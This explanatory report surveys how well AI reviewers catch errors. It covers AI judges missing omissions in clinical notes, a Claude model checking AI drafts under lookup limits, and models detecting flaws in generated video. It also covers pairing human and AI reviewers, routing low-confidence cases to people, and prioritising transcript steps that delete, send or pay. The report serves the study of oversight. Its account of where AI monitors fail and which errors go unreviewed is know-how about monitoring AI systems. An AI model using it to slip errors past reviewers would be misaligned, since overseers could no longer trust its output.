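An AI reviewer can work continuously without getting bored, but it can have blind spots of its own, such as omissions. In August 2026, Fox and colleagues described AI judges of clinical notes that did little better than chance at detecting omissions, even when the researchers compared each faulty note's rating with that of its correct version. In practice, a judge sees only one note and has to decide whether to flag it, which is harder. The researchers tried five kinds of remedy.

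| Remedy | Effect on detecting omissions |
|---|---|
| Asking the judge to check completeness as well as accuracy | More flags on faulty and correct notes alike |
| Asking for a score instead of yes or no | Fewer flags on both |
| Asking eight times and averaging | Little change |
| Rewording the instructions | Detection rose from 13% to 26%, with 12% false alarms |
| Letting software rewrite the instructions | No gain on new notes |

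The first two remedies mostly changed the judge's criterion, not its sensitivity. Telling a judge to look for omissions made it more likely to flag any note, whether faulty or correct. The reworded instructions did improve the judge's performance, but it still missed three quarters of the faulty notes and wrongly flagged about one correct note in eight.

Fox and colleagues explain the failures by noting that an omission leaves no text for the judge to examine. Giving the judge something specific to look up helped. In one method, a model lists the facts in the conversation between doctor and patient without seeing the note, then checks whether each fact is in the note. This caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the correct ones. A single long instruction telling a model to do the same thing caught 36.9%, with 6.2% false alarms. Both methods had a sensitivity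 of about 1.2, so the second caught more omissions mainly because it flagged notes more readily.

People also find more discrepancies when they search for a specific one. "Is the penicillin allergy in the note?" is easier to answer than "Is anything missing?" But even the better method missed 63% of the notes with omissions, and it failed when a fact was missing from its proper place but mentioned elsewhere in the note. Results also depend on the model. Without any special method, a judge from another model family detected about 20% of omissions with few false alarms, though it was much better at detecting added or altered facts.

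AI reviewers may also miss errors because they don't look. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a Claude model reviewed drafts written by AI and could look up the source of each figure. When the researchers limited it to one lookup per draft, it caught 32% of the faulty drafts. With three lookups it caught 48%, and with nine it caught all of them. When it could choose, it almost always checked everything or nothing, depending on whether checking seemed worthwhile. In one of the tests, it looked up the line that exposed the wrong figure 20 times and corrected the figure every time. Its misses were therefore unlike those of the radiologists who looked at the gorilla without noticing it, and the remedy is to make it check more.

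### Can AI models check video?

In 2025, AI models were much worse than people at finding errors in generated video. Chinchure and colleagues used a strict rule to match reported errors to known ones. New human annotators matched 26.8% of the known errors, compared with 12.6% for the best single model they tested and 13.3% for a combination of several model calls. The single model saw only two frames per second, so it could easily have missed a brief error.

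Tang and colleagues tested 19 models in 2026, mostly at five frames per second. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best overall, told real videos from generated ones 74% of the time, compared with 94% for human experts. When asked to pick all the errors in a video from six options, it was completely right 9.8% of the time, compared with 80.3% for the experts. Newer models may do better, but other recent tests suggest that models are still weak at vision.

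*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across the test, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) examined 8,573 wrong answers to a different set of visual questions and attributed 53% to perception and 5% to abstract reasoning. The most common single failure was missing a decisive visual cue.

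In *HumanSightBench* (2026), the best of eight models solved 65.6% of the questions within three tries. The benchmark includes only questions that people can solve, and Kelly and colleagues likewise chose tasks that people find easy. These tests therefore show that models miss things people see, but cannot show whether the reverse also happens. None of the tests uses long generated videos.

### When a person and an AI make a good pair

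An AI reviewer helps a human reviewer by catching errors the person misses, so its overall accuracy can be misleading. Suppose a person misses 61% of errors. One AI model catches 50% of all errors but only 20% of those the person misses, so together they miss 49%. Another model catches 40% of all errors, including 40% of those the person misses, so together they miss 37%. The second model is more useful to the person, provided it doesn't raise too many false alarms.

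Some evidence suggests that people and models find different things difficult. Tang and colleagues sorted their videos into three levels by how realistic they looked to people. From the least realistic level to the most, the experts' accuracy at recognising generated videos fell from 96% to 90%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 68% to 77%. However, the model's accuracy at identifying specific errors fell from 19% to 4%, so it would add little on the videos where the experts most needed help.

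AI judges were particularly weak at catching omissions. The physicians who reviewed AI-drafted messages did not share that particular weakness, though they too missed most omissions. It might therefore make sense for the AI to check what a text says while the person concentrates on what it leaves out, but nobody has tested this on the same texts.

Detection software has already been used in place of a second human reader in screening mammography. According to *Is computer aided detection (CAD) cost effective in screening mammography?*, one radiologist with the software found 7.02 cancers per 1,000 women, and two radiologists found 7.06. The radiologist with software recalled 3.9% of the women instead of 3.4%, which amounts to about five more false alarms per 1,000 women.

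A team can test whether an AI model complements its human reviewers by giving both the same planted errors and counting how many of the people's misses the model catches. The test needs known answers because the people and the model can agree and both be wrong. Bui and Mai (2026), in *Who Should Verify?*, similarly argue that choosing between AI reviewers requires independently verified answers, and they calculate the smallest number a team needs to choose safely.

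### Choosing what to review

When reviewers cannot read everything, one option is to have the agent rate its confidence and send only the doubtful cases to a person. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how much review this would take. They tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. They set each system's confidence threshold using half of the cases, tested it on the other half, and assumed that a human reviewer would get 90% of the doubtful cases right.

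Two of the systems were almost equally accurate but needed different amounts of review to reach a target of 76% correct.

| | Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with no review | 72.5% | 72.8% |
| Share of cases sent to a reviewer | 29.6% | 39.2% |
| Accuracy on the cases not sent | 84% | 78% |
| Lowest reviewer accuracy that still meets the target | 67.7% | 80.5% |

Sonnet 5 needed less review because its confidence better predicted which answers were wrong. Higher accuracy targets required much more review. To reach 85%, every system had to send more than 90% of its cases to a reviewer. No system could exceed 90% accuracy, because the reviewers were assumed to be 90% accurate.

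That assumption matters a lot because no clinician reviewed the cases. The figures for Sonnet 5 imply that about 54% of the cases it sent to reviewers were wrong. If reviewers missed 61% of those errors, as the programmers did, and never changed a correct answer to a wrong one, about 67% of the reviewed cases would end up correct, slightly below the minimum in the table. Clinicians might do much better, particularly because errors would be common among the cases they saw.

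Relying on the agent's confidence also leaves its confident errors unreviewed. About 16% of the answers that Sonnet 5 would have sent out without review were wrong. A reviewer should therefore also check a random sample of the confident cases.

*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that reviewers should consider how much harm an error would do, whether a review could fix it and how long the review would take, as well as how likely the error is. Suppose a summary has a 30% chance of containing an error that would waste 10 minutes, while a command to delete files has a 2% chance of destroying 20 hours of work. If a reviewer catches 70% of errors, and checking takes five minutes for the summary and four for the command, then each minute of checking saves on average about 25 seconds on the summary and more than four minutes on the command. The reviewer should check the command first, although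 it is much less likely to be wrong.

By the same reasoning, steps within a transcript that delete, send or pay for something deserve attention wherever they occur. Early steps deserve more attention than they usually get, because most errors in the failed runs that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined came early. In 88% of the cases where the log contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, no agent acted on that evidence. A reviewer who works backwards from the final report may run out of time before reaching either kind of step.
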